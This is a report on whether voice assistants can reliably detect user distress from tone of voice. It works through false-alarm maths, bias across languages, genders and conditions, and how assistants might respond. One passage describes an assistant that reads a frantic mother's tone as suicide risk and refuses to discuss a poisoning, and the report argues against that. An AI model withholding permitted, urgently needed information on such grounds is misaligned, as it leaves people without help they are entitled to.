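The readings on offer differ in what they are meant to match.

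| Company | Result | What a correct answer means |
|---|---|---|
| Hume AI | Probabilities for emotions and other qualities of a recording | Listeners would judge the voice the same way |
| Canary Speech | Screening result for depression and anxiety disorders | The person has the disorder |
| Kintsugi (closed, technology released) | Screening result for depression | The person's questionnaire answers indicate at least moderate depression |

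A developer can't choose between these products by comparing their accuracy figures, because the products measure different things. Suppose a man who has been depressed for a month cheerfully asks his assistant to play some music. Hume's software might classify his voice as happy, and Canary's, given enough speech, might flag depression. Both results could be correct, and neither would show whether he wants help at that moment.

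## How often would an alarm be right, and for whom would it fail?

If one user in a thousand is in distress, a detector that classifies 90% of users correctly can still be wrong in more than 99% of its alarms. Users who are not in distress are so numerous that false alarms from a small share of them can far outnumber the correct alarms. The detector would also be wrong more often for some groups, because language, age and illness affect the voice, as emotion does.

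### From error rates to correct alarms

The positive predictive value, or share of alarms that are correct, depends on the base rate of distress as well as on the detector. A correct alarm needs a user in distress and a detector that notices, a combination that occurs for base rate × sensitivity of all users. A false alarm needs a user who is not in distress and a detector that gets this wrong, which occurs for (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity) of them. Every alarm is one or the other, so:

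positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

Suppose one million people use an assistant, 1 in 1,000 of them is in distress, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 800 | 99,900 | 100,700 |
| No alarm | 200 | 899,100 | 899,300 |
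| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

About 0.8% of the alarms are right, and the invented error rates behind that figure are generous to the detector. In one of the larger tests of any voice product, Kintsugi's depression tool had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 74%.

An alarm raises the chance that a user is in distress from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 126, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 4,500. But a developer who assumes every alarm means a user is in distress will be wrong 125 times out of 126.

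The same detector would do much better on a crisis line where 20% of callers are in acute distress. Of 1,000 callers, it would flag 160 of the 200 in acute distress and 80 of the other 800, so 67% of its alarms would be right. Its error rates have not changed. The calculation is easier to follow with odds:

odds of distress after an alarm = odds before the alarm × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

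The last part is 80% / 10%, so an alarm multiplies the odds of distress by eight wherever the developer installs the software. The odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1 on the crisis line, and from 1:999 to 8:999 among the million users. For half the alarms to be right at that second base rate, a detector with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity of 99.92%, or about one false alarm for every 1,250 users who are not in distress.

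### How common is distress among AI users?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users fall into both groups. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Software that checks every message therefore has to find something rarer than software that assesses each user once a week.

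OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially. But *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, a November 2026 paper on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, still cites the 0.15%, so there may be no newer figure. ChatGPT had grown to more than one billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If the share has stayed the same, it now amounts to about 1.5 million people a week.

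This estimates how many users show certain signs in conversation, which differs from how many are suicidal. It leaves out anyone who hides suicidal thoughts, and in the pooled studies by McHugh and colleagues, most people who died by suicide had not expressed any. It can also include people whom OpenAI's software misread, and because the signs are so rare, even a low error rate can greatly inflate the estimate. If the true share were 0.05% and the software wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users, it would report 0.15%. OpenAI makes a similar point about a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With 99% sensitivity and specificity, for example, only about 1% of positive results would be right.

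The definition matters even more than the measurement. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. They found that 0.21% were about mental health if a real person had to be explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90%, or 23 times as many, if the subject only had to come up.

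They also checked their classifier against human reviewers on 370 randomly chosen conversations. It had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, and 67% of its positive results were right. These figures imply that the reviewers considered about one conversation in ten to be about mental health. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.21%, only about 3.5% of positive results would be right. The broad figure is also shaky, because the classifier flagged 4.90% of conversations, and one with a specificity of 95% would flag about 5% even if none concerned mental health. The classifier may have been more accurate than this on the full collection, since 370 conversations are too few to measure its specificity precisely.

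The table applies the detector from the first example to each of these base rates.

| What the detector has to find | Base rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent (OpenAI) | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | 0.15% | 1.2% |
| Conversations seeking help for a psychological problem (McBain and colleagues) | 0.21% | 1.7% |
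| Conversations that touch on mental health (McBain and colleagues) | 4.90% | 29% |
| Callers in acute distress on the imagined crisis line | 20% | 67% |

A real detector would not have the same error rates for all five, but a low base rate would make its alarms less reliable for any of them. The text model that Ma, El Hachem and colleagues tested on Lebanese crisis calls flagged 22 calls as high-risk, and 16 of those alarms (73%) were right. If it had the same error rates among ChatGPT users, 0.15% of whom show explicit signs of suicidal planning, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right.

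These base rates all come from the content of chatbot conversations, and no company seems to have published one for distress in a voice assistant. The rate is probably lower on a kitchen speaker used mostly to set timers and higher in an app that people talk to at night about their problems. It also depends on the kind of distress. Many more people are upset on a given day than are planning suicide, so an alarm for being upset would be right more often than one for suicide planning, but it would also more often reach someone who would have felt better by the evening without help.

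### Thirty conversations a month

The first example counted each user once, but an assistant could listen every day. If a user who is not in distress has a 10% chance of a false alarm in each session, and the sessions are independent, then over 30 sessions:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

Nearly every user would get at least one false alarm within a month, and the average user would get three, for a total of about three million across a million users.

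A detector's errors for the same person tend to be correlated, because people sound much the same from session to session. In the German read-aloud study, 67% of the variation in loudness came from lasting differences among speakers and their phones. If the detector treats quiet speech as a sign of sadness, a man who always talks quietly may set it off most days. False alarms are then concentrated among some users, so the share who get at least one is lower than the 96% calculated for independent errors.

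How far the figure drops depends on how much users' false alarm rates differ. If half of users have a rate of 2% per session and the other half 18%, the average is still 10%, but only 73% of users get a false alarm within 30 sessions. In the most extreme case, the detector is wrong about the same 10% of people in every session and never about anyone else. Only those 10% then get false alarms, but each of them gets 30 a month. The total number of false alarms is the same in every version of the example, so a lower percentage only means that they fall on fewer people. The quiet man would soon find the assistant unbearable if it asked him every morning whether he was all right.

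Missed cases also repeat in the same people. A woman whose voice sounds ordinary when she feels hopeless will probably sound ordinary all week, so listening every day may not help detect her distress. If errors were independent, a detector with 80% sensitivity would miss a distressed user five times in a row in only 1 of 3,125 cases, and daily listening would eventually find almost everyone.

The developer could try to reduce false alarms by acting only when the software flags a user in two sessions. If the errors were independent and the distress lasted through both sessions, this would raise the share of correct alarms from 0.8% to 6%, but lower the sensitivity to 64%. It would do much less to prevent false alarms about the man who always talks quietly.

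### What a correlation of 0.24 would catch

The detector described so far is hypothetical. In the Texas study of students' voice recordings, a real model's predictions of sadness had a correlation of 0.24 with the sadness students reported. The model used both the words and the sound of the recordings.

To turn a correlation into an alarm, the developer has to decide how many recordings to flag. Suppose the software flags the 5% with the highest predicted sadness, and the aim is to find the 5% whose speakers reported the most sadness. If predicted and reported sadness follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with a correlation of 0.24, the flagged recordings would include about 12% of those with the most reported sadness. Flagging 5% of recordings at random would find 5% of them.

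| Recordings flagged, out of 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed, out of the 50 saddest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (top 5%) | 6 | 44 | 44 |
| 200 (top 20%) | 18 | 182 | 32 |

The software finds 6 of the 50 saddest recordings, more than twice as many as chance would, but misses the other 44. Flagging four times as many recordings finds three times as many of the saddest, but also raises 138 more false alarms.

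The normal model fits only roughly, because the students' sadness ratings bunched near zero. The example also favors the software, because its target, the saddest 5% of recordings, is far more common than suicidal planning. Some of those recordings may come from students who were just having a bad afternoon.

### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The next table shows how many of each the detector from the first example would produce, again for one million users, 1,000 of them in distress. The counts assume that the scores of users with and without distress follow bell curves of equal width.

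| Specificity | Distressed users found | Distressed users missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 945 | 55 | 299,700 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 800 | 200 | 99,900 | 0.8% |
| 99% | 420 | 580 | 9,990 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 167 | 833 | 999 | 14% |

Even the strictest setting is wrong six times out of seven, and it misses five distressed users out of six. No row is best in itself, because the right choice depends on what happens after the alarm. It makes sense to respond to a user when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

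chance of distress × benefit to a distressed user > (1 − chance of distress) × cost to a user who is fine

This means the assistant should respond only when the chance of distress is above cost / (cost + benefit). If reaching one distressed user is worth 200 unnecessary questions, it should ask whenever the chance is above 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. Sending an unnecessary ambulance is far worse than asking an unnecessary question. If one useful ambulance is worth only four unnecessary ones, the chance has to be above 20%, and in every setting in the table, fewer than 20% of alarms are correct.

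At 90% specificity, 0.8% of alarms are right on average, but the alarms added by lowering specificity from 99% to 90% are right less often. The change finds 380 more distressed users and adds 89,910 false alarms, or 237 for each extra person. A developer who would accept at most 200 should stay closer to 99%, even if the average at 90% seems good enough for the question. Moving from 99.9% to 99% adds 36 false alarms per extra person, and moving from 90% to 70% adds nearly 1,400.

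Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, runs a text classifier that flags possible suicidal thoughts and also fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. A novelist may therefore trigger it, but the response is a banner listing helplines, which the novelist can ignore.

OpenAI's parental alerts are a more serious response, since a false alarm could frighten a family and expose a teenager's private conversation. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American organisation Common Sense Media, tested them after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no alert arrived. Only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics triggered alerts. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech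 Times UK, 2026) reports that 450 prompts produced two alerts and that OpenAI disputes the findings.

The institute infers that the alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, the system avoids alarming parents over a single remark but can miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time. OpenAI says that recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge. The test doesn't show how many false alerts the system avoids, so we can't tell from it whether the threshold is too high. The testers also typed suicidal thoughts in plain words, whereas a detector that relied on tone of voice would have much less information.

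### When one threshold meets different voices

The error rates so far apply equally to all users, but a group's rates can be very different if something other than distress changes its members' scores. Suppose a condition that flattens the voice raises the scores of people who have it by one standard deviation. At the threshold that gives other users a 10% false alarm rate, people with the condition would have a 39% rate. If a group's scores were one standard deviation lower instead, its false alarm rate would be only 1%, but the detector would find 44% of its distressed users instead of 80%.

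Language and culture are the best-studied source of such differences, at least for emotion in general. Laukka and Elfenbein (2021), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, pooled 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. People recognised many emotions in voices from other cultures more often than chance, but they did better with voices from their own, and this advantage grew with the cultural distance between speaker and listener. For example, where guessing would have been right 11% of the time, Dutch listeners identified the emotion in 47% of Dutch recordings and 38% of Korean ones, while Korean listeners identified it in 43% of Korean recordings and 36% of Dutch ones.

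Software learns from listeners' judgments, so it can pick up their habits. In *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026), German listeners were better than Chinese listeners at finding the sad parts of recordings, and Chinese listeners were slightly better at finding the angry parts. Both groups generally did better than the software, which did worst on sadness. If a company hired raters in only one country, its alarm would reflect how people there judge whether a voice sounds sad.

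In *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, Halmai and Gosztolya (2026) trained a classifier on about 100 hours of English podcasts and tested it on recordings in Taiwanese Mandarin, using listeners' ratings as the labels. On the development clips, it generally scored about 0.05 to 0.1 lower than a classifier trained on 100 hours of Mandarin. They then gave the English classifier some further training in Mandarin. The table compares concordance correlations on the test clips.

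| Scale | 100 hours of Mandarin only | English first, then Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.554 | 0.548 (10 hours) |
| Valence | 0.271 | 0.274 (20 hours) |
| Dominance | 0.087 | 0.112 (10 hours) |

A developer can thus adapt a classifier to a new language with a fraction of the usual data, though valence needs more data than arousal does. Valence was difficult to predict even with 100 hours of Mandarin. The winner of the 2025 English contest scored 0.642 for valence, though on different clips and with a more elaborate system. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect the speech encoder is the cause, because it was trained mostly on English, but they say this is hard to verify. If they are right, a Mandarin speaker could get an assistant that detects agitation reasonably well but can barely tell whether it is pleasant.

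### Gender

The Australian crisis-line study and the Colive Voice project found different vocal signs in men and women, so a detector may well make different errors for each.

*CO-VADA* (2025) reports that, with ordinary training, the gap between men and women in sensitivity (the true-positive rate) was 0.240 for sad speech, 0.279 for fear and 0.379 for happiness. A gap of 0.24 would mean, for example, that the software found 80% of one gender's sad clips and 56% of the other's. A distress alarm with those rates would miss 200 of every 1,000 distressed users of one gender and 440 of the other.

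The paper's proposed method, which uses voice conversion to vary the training clips, narrowed the gaps for fear and sadness to 0.229 each, though the gap for sadness was smaller to begin with. Overall accuracy hardly changed. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared 13 other methods on acted and natural speech and found that some consistently reduce the gap without lowering overall accuracy.

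*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) reports gender gaps in audio language models as well. The gaps vary by model and language, and a model with a smaller gap than others in one language may have a larger one in another. Giving the models a transcript as well as the audio often made them more accurate, but it widened the gap for some. English was generally the easiest language and Japanese the hardest. A developer who has tested an assistant on English-speaking men and women therefore can't assume that the result holds for Japanese speakers.

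Even if the detector had the same error rates for every group, its alarms would be right more often in groups where distress is more common. If the rate of distress is 5 in 1,000 in one group and 1 in 1,000 in another, the detector from the first example will be right in 3.9% of its alarms for the first group and 0.8% for the second.

### Accent

Researchers studying accents have mostly measured transcription. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a test of voice AI systems, found that speech recognition made 1.5 to 2 times as many word errors with people speaking English as a second language as with native speakers, a bigger difference than between regional accents. *TRIDENT* (2025), which describes a system for emergency calls in Caribbean English, cites an earlier test in which five commercial speech recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. On Jamaican Patois,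 a large version of Whisper had an error rate of 89%, while a smaller version given further training had an error rate of 30%.

Software that predicts feelings usually does better with words than with tone, so these figures matter for detecting distress even though none of them measures it. If the transcript is wrong, the detector has to rely more on the sound. The problem may be worst in an emergency. *TRIDENT* draws on research into how people under mental strain slip back into the dialect they grew up with, so a caller whose speech the software normally transcribes well could become harder to transcribe when frightened.

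An accent might also lead software to misjudge tone. Languages differ in rhythm and in how they use pitch, and people carry some of that into a second language. A classifier trained on English might mistake these differences for boredom or irritation, but nobody seems to have measured how often this would set off a distress alarm.

### Age, autism and Parkinson's disease

Older people often speak more slowly, in a breathier and less steady voice, which software could mistake for low mood. Training data could also cause the opposite error. In the Chinese hotline study by Su and colleagues, teenagers were overrepresented in the high-risk clips, so a classifier that picked up on this would flag calm teenagers too readily and older people not readily enough. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech software, cites work on demographic bias in speech-based health models,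 but no one seems to have measured how distress detection in voice assistants differs between age groups.

Autistic people often use prosody differently from other speakers. Some talk in an even tone whatever they feel, and others vary their pitch more than listeners expect. A detector could mistake the even tone for dejection and the wide pitch range for agitation. It could also miss real distress in an autistic user who doesn't show it in a way that non-autistic raters recognise.

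Parkinson's disease affects the muscles used in speech and commonly makes the voice soft, breathy and monotonous. Depression can flatten speech too, so the two are easy to confuse. Software that flagged every flat voice would raise the alarm for most people with Parkinson's, including those in good spirits. If it learned to ignore flatness in this group, it would lose one of its main clues to depression, which many of them have. Comparing each person with their own usual voice would help if the disease's effect on speech stayed the same, but Parkinson's gets worse over time, so the assistant might report a change in the disease as a change in mood.

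These predictions about autism and Parkinson's are based on how people with each condition speak. There appear to be no published figures for how often a distress detector is wrong about either group, and the existing crisis-line studies are too small to provide them. The Lebanese test had only 18 high-risk calls across all groups. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within five points, a developer would need roughly 246 distressed people from each group. If 1 in 1,000 autistic users were in distress, the developer would have to assess about 246,000 autistic users to find that many, using a method that didn't rely on their voices.

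## What should an assistant do when a user sounds distressed?

An assistant that detects distress in a user's voice should ask a question and base its next step on the user's answer. Tone alone is too unreliable to justify alerting a relative or calling the police. In the example with one million users, only 1 alarm in 126 was right, so the first response has to be something the 125 people flagged by mistake can easily tolerate.

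### What a mistake costs

The table lists the main options, roughly in order of the harm a false alarm would do.

| Response | What a false alarm does | What a missed case does |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler reply | Slows down or patronises someone who wanted a quick answer | Leaves an upset user with a brisk reply |
| Check-in question | Interrupts the user, who may feel watched | Leaves the user to raise the subject alone |
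| Offered helpline | Suggests that the user may be suicidal, though the user can ignore it | Leaves the user to look for help |
| Restricted features | Denies the user information or a service | Lets a suicidal user obtain dangerous information |
| Review by a person | Exposes a private conversation to a stranger | Leaves the judgement to software |
| Alert to a relative | Frightens the family and may reveal something private | Leaves people who could help unaware |
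| Call to emergency services | Brings police or an ambulance to someone who is fine | May cost the user's life |

Which response is worse can depend on the user's circumstances. If the user lives with a violent partner, alerting that partner could be worse than calling an ambulance needlessly.

Users may not notice a gentler reply, which makes it seem harmless but also means they can't correct it. A man who always talks quietly would get slow, soothing answers every morning without knowing why. If the assistant asked him how he was, he could say that this is his normal voice, and it could stop asking.

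Restricting features because of a user's tone could be dangerous even when the software correctly detects distress. A mother whose toddler has just swallowed some tablets will sound frantic when she asks how many are poisonous. An assistant that treated her tone as a sign of suicide risk and refused to discuss overdoses would withhold information she urgently needs.

When an assistant fails to detect distress, the user is usually no worse off than if the feature didn't exist. But someone who believes the assistant will notice a crisis may wait for it to respond instead of calling a friend.

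### Asking without doing harm

Two reviews found no significant harm from asking people about suicide, despite a common worry that it will put the idea in their heads. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled the results of 13 articles. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and combined eight that compared people who had been asked with people who had not. Asking had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, self-injury or psychological distress, though the researchers say more high-quality trials are needed to settle the question.

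Repeated questions also seem to be safe. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* describes a study in which researchers asked people about their mood and suicidal thoughts five times a day for a week. The questions did not increase thoughts of self-harm in any of the four groups, including one made up of people who had recently attempted suicide. But people who join such a study expect these questions, while a user who has just asked for a recipe might find a question about suicide alarming or insulting. The assistant can start with a milder question and ask about suicide only if the user's answer gives it a reason to.

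The wording of a question about self-harm can strongly affect the answer. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* (McCabe, Bergen and colleagues, 2023) analysed 46 video-recorded assessments of patients at an English emergency department for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Most of the clinicians' first questions on the subject were yes/no questions whose grammar favoured one answer. "Do you have any plans to harm yourself?" favours a no, because people use "any" mainly in negative statements. Patients disclosed self-harm in response to 8% of the questions that favoured a no and 65% of those that favoured a yes (60% by the paper's own counts).

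Clinicians chose their own wording, so they may have asked more hopeful questions of patients who seemed safer, although an earlier study by the same group found no sign of this. McCabe and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which doctors who asked whether patients had "some" other concerns uncovered more concerns than doctors who asked about "any".

Assistants routinely use the less effective wording. In the weather example, asking whether the user needs anything else invites a no, so the reply "No, I'm fine" is weak evidence of how the user feels. An open question such as "How has your day been?" would be better. The patients in the emergency department gave longer answers to open questions and often described mixed feelings.

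A question is also safer than a statement such as "You sound depressed". A user who is fine has to contradict the statement, and one who was hiding something may feel exposed. Studies of people flagged by other methods suggest how often users would object. In *Psychological distress over time among adolescent Soluna users*, questionnaire answers triggered a risk response for 140 participants at the start of the study, and 30 of them replied that the flag was a mistake. Almost any sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm was enough to trigger the response. In *Acceptability and Feasibility of "Village," a Digital Communication App for Young People*, software reacted to words such as "burden" on three occasions, and all three people said they were fine. Some of those who objected may have been hiding distress, but telling them how they felt would still have contradicted what they said.

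### Do people use the help they are offered?

Many assistants and websites show a helpline number when someone mentions suicide, but this helps only if people use it. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, tested a way to persuade more people to do so on Koko, an app where users write about their problems and support one another. Morris is one of Koko's founders.

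Koko used software, with human moderators for uncertain cases, to flag 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. It showed all of them a list of crisis services and asked half of them how likely they were to use it. Only 21.8% said "very likely". The others could choose a reason for their reluctance and read a short reply. The most common reasons were that they just wanted to chat (53.1%), that they didn't want the police called (42.5%) and that their thoughts were too intense (30.7%). Users worried about the police, for example, learned that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

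Several hours later, 48.9% of the users who received this extra step said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. Only 41% of the participants answered the follow-up questions. If we count everyone who didn't answer as not having used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%.

A Dutch trial did not find the same benefit. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited people with severe suicidal thoughts who had taken a self-test on the helpline's website and were reluctant to get in touch. Half received a message that addressed their reason for holding back, with quotes from counsellors and a person who had sought help. The rest received general advice. Of those who received the tailored message, 33.1% clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who received general advice,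 a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored message did slightly increase how likely people said they were to contact the helpline later.

About a third of each group used the link, whereas fewer than 10% of people who take the ordinary self-test go on to the helpline's contact page. The comparison is rough because the participants had volunteered for a study, but asking people what is holding them back and then giving them a direct link may matter more than the wording of the message. A voice assistant could offer to call the helpline.

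Following up on a referral takes more effort than pressing a button. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 654 American callers whom a crisis line had referred to health care. About two weeks later, 41.9% had followed through. All 654 had chosen to call a helpline, so the share would probably be lower among people approached by a device.

### Reviewers, relatives and the police

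Some companies go further and involve another person. OpenAI does this in two ways in ChatGPT. It describes both as responses to conversations about suicide or self-harm and doesn't mention tone of voice.

The first is for adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in May that users could name one adult to be told about a serious safety concern. That person has a week to accept. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, which describes the current version, an alert has to pass through several stages:

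1. Software detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that signals a serious concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Without this notice, the conversation doesn't go to a reviewer.
3. Trained reviewers assess the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this within an hour.
4. If the reviewers are concerned, the contact receives a short message that suicide came up and a suggestion to check in. The message contains no transcript, and the sample version warns that it may not reflect how the user feels.

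The second is for teenagers. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that safety notifications are on by default once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and that reviewers assess each case before the parent is notified. Parents cannot read the conversations. Either side can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that OpenAI expects occasional false alarms but prefers to alert parents anyway.

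*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens when people respond to alerts from a chatbot, in this case Sona, a mental health chatbot that users can talk or type to. In April, 624 adults answered a questionnaire, and 81 reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. In July, another 650 adults took part. A language model also checked the transcript of every conversation, and 172 people triggered at least one alert through the questionnaire or the model. All the July participants had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, so alerts were more common than they would be among ordinary users.

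Clinicians tried to reach people within about 11 minutes of an alert, on average. They reached 31% of the people flagged in April and 42% of those flagged in July, when they also used text messages. Most of the people they couldn't reach kept using the chatbot. One of the 365 alerts led to a call to emergency services.

In that case, the user had ignored calls, emails and texts after the first alert. After a second alert a month later, the user texted a clinician about current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The user refused to make a safety plan, and the clinician couldn't reach the emergency contact, so the clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. Local police visited the user, who denied wanting to die and was not taken to hospital.

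We can't tell from this case whether the check helped. The user might have felt better by then, or might have told the police whatever would make them leave. One case also can't show how often welfare checks save lives or do harm. Police in the United States have killed people during such checks, and even the possibility of a check can keep people from seeking help, as the Koko users' answers show. Glasner and colleagues suggest that when a user has a therapist and it is safe to contact them, doing so may be better than calling emergency services. Most of the people they reached were already in treatment.

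A flat voice is not enough reason to send the police if even a written statement about a concrete plan led to this much uncertainty. An assistant should call emergency services only on evidence that a person can check, such as the user's own words or the sound of someone collapsing.

### Let the voice prompt a question

A developer can use tone more safely by splitting the decision into two steps. The voice software can only prompt a question, and the user's answer decides whether anything else happens. In the example of one million users, suppose that among those asked, 80% of the users in distress give an answer that indicates distress (80% sensitivity), and so do 5% of the users who are not in distress (95% specificity).

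| Stage | In distress | Not in distress | Share in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| The voice triggers a question | 800 | 99,900 | 0.8% |
| The answer indicates distress | 640 | 4,995 | 11% |

The voice multiplies the odds of distress by 8 (80% / 10%), and the answer multiplies them by another 16 (80% / 5%):

odds after both steps = 1:999 × 8 × 16 = 128:999, or about 11%

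The design misses 360 distressed users. The voice software never flags 200 of them, and the other 160 give an answer that doesn't indicate distress.

The voice is mainly useful for deciding which users to ask. If the assistant asked all one million users, it would find 800 of the 1,000 in distress, but it would also ask 999,000 people needlessly. The voice software flags 100,700 users. Asking only those users would find 640 people in distress, compared with about 81 if the assistant asked the same number at random.

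These figures assume that the question works equally well for users whom the software flags and for everyone else, which is probably too optimistic. Some false alarms will come from people who are mildly sad, and they are more likely than a user with a cold to say that something is wrong. If this let 10% of the false alarms through instead of 5%, only 6% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

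The other risk is that people who hide their distress will also hide it when the assistant asks. Listening to tone is supposed to be most useful for these users. If only 8% of them disclosed their distress, the rate McCabe and colleagues found for questions worded to invite a "no", the design would find 64 distressed users instead of 640.

When someone sounds distressed but says no when asked, the assistant should accept the answer and drop the subject, perhaps after saying that the user can bring it up at any time. In the example, 95,065 people set off the voice software and then give an answer that doesn't indicate distress. Of these, 160 are in distress, or 1 in 594, so alerting a relative each time would alarm 593 families for every user it might help.

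If the user says that something is wrong, the assistant can ask what happened and whether the user wants to talk about it or contact someone. If the answer suggests hopelessness or danger, it should ask directly about suicide. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* found that an explicit question about suicidality made a text model's assessments more accurate, though part of the improvement may come from how the study defined a need for support. If the user describes a plan, the assistant can offer to call a helpline. The company can apply the same safeguards as it does to a typed message, because the assistant is now responding to what the user said and no longer needs the voice score.

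Asking first also makes human review more practical. If each case took five minutes, reviewing every voice alarm would take about 8,400 hours, while reviewing only the users whose answers indicated distress would take about 470.

Other people may overhear a question that the assistant asks aloud. A teenager might not want a kitchen speaker to ask about her mood in front of her parents. The assistant could keep the first question general and send anything more personal to her phone. It also needs to limit how often it asks, because false alarms add up with daily use.

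Koko used this two-step approach with written posts. After the software flagged a post, the user chose the problem troubling them most or said that the software had made a mistake. Users who mentioned suicide or self-injury got further questions about suicidal thoughts, past attempts and current plans. As soon as an answer indicated high risk, the questions stopped and the list of crisis services appeared.

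Of the flagged users, 65.5% confirmed they were in crisis. About half of the others said the flag was wrong, and the rest had been writing about someone else. In an earlier test on more than 10,000 posts, 90% of the software's flags had been correct. Crises were rarer among Koko's users than in the test posts, which could largely explain the difference. The software had a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 98%, and it flagged 5.4% of the people who posted. If those error rates held, about 65% of the flags would be correct. The close match could be a coincidence, since the calculation treats each user as having written one post.

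But some users who denied being in crisis may not have been telling the truth. Of those who had called the flag a mistake and later answered the follow-up questions, 40.7% said they had used a crisis service. That is a good reason to show everyone the helpline, whatever they answer. Doing so barely inconveniences users who are fine, and it lets the others call without admitting anything to the assistant.

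### The case for earlier help

Karim Alghoul of the University of Ottawa wants software to offer support before a user asks for it. He led the development of UbiMyTherapist, a prototype that the news site The Next Web covered in June 2026. The university's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI* describes a system for smartwatches, phones and earbuds that combines a user's medical history, material from clinical psychology and an estimate of the user's current emotional state. The estimate can come from heart rate variability, tone of voice or text.

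The best argument for this approach is that many people in danger never ask for help, so an assistant that waits to be asked will not reach them. In *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, software searched Chinese social media comments for signs of suicidal thoughts, and the researchers messaged 12,486 of the people who wrote such comments. Of the 1,403 who gave usable answers to a questionnaire, half had at least a vague suicide plan, and 52% had not sought help from anyone.

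However, the software found these people from their writing. UbiMyTherapist doesn't yet provide comparable evidence for the voice. In his thesis, *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, Al Ghoul (2026) developed emotion recognition from pulse signals, using recordings from 31 people. Then 24 people compared the full prototype with three simpler versions based on GPT-4o and rated the full version higher for empathy and personalisation.

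Alghoul concludes that real-time emotional context makes a real difference. But the full version of the system also had information about the user's history, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the emotional estimates contributed. People may also rate a reply as empathetic even when the estimate behind it is wrong. The university says that live interventions triggered by a smartwatch are still planned, so the study didn't test whether the system chooses the right moment to interrupt.

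*Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026) presents EmBot, a chatbot that starts a conversation when a wearable device detects signs of stress. The researchers interviewed mental health experts about EmBot and describe the work as exploratory.

Crisis lines could use voice analysis with less risk. New Atlas described the Concordia University classifier as an "emotional dashboard" for suicide hotline workers. A trained operator who sees "fear" on a screen has also heard what the caller said, can ask about it and can ignore the reading if it seems wrong. A false alarm takes a moment's attention. A missed case could be more serious if "calm" on the screen led a tired operator to doubt a real concern.

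### Objections to acting on the voice

Some critics reject inferring distress from the voice. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, argued in *Nature* in 2021 that companies were using the pandemic as a pretext to push unproven emotion-recognition tools into workplaces and schools. Barrett's work on faces gives this argument scientific support, since a flat voice, like a frown, has many causes besides sadness.

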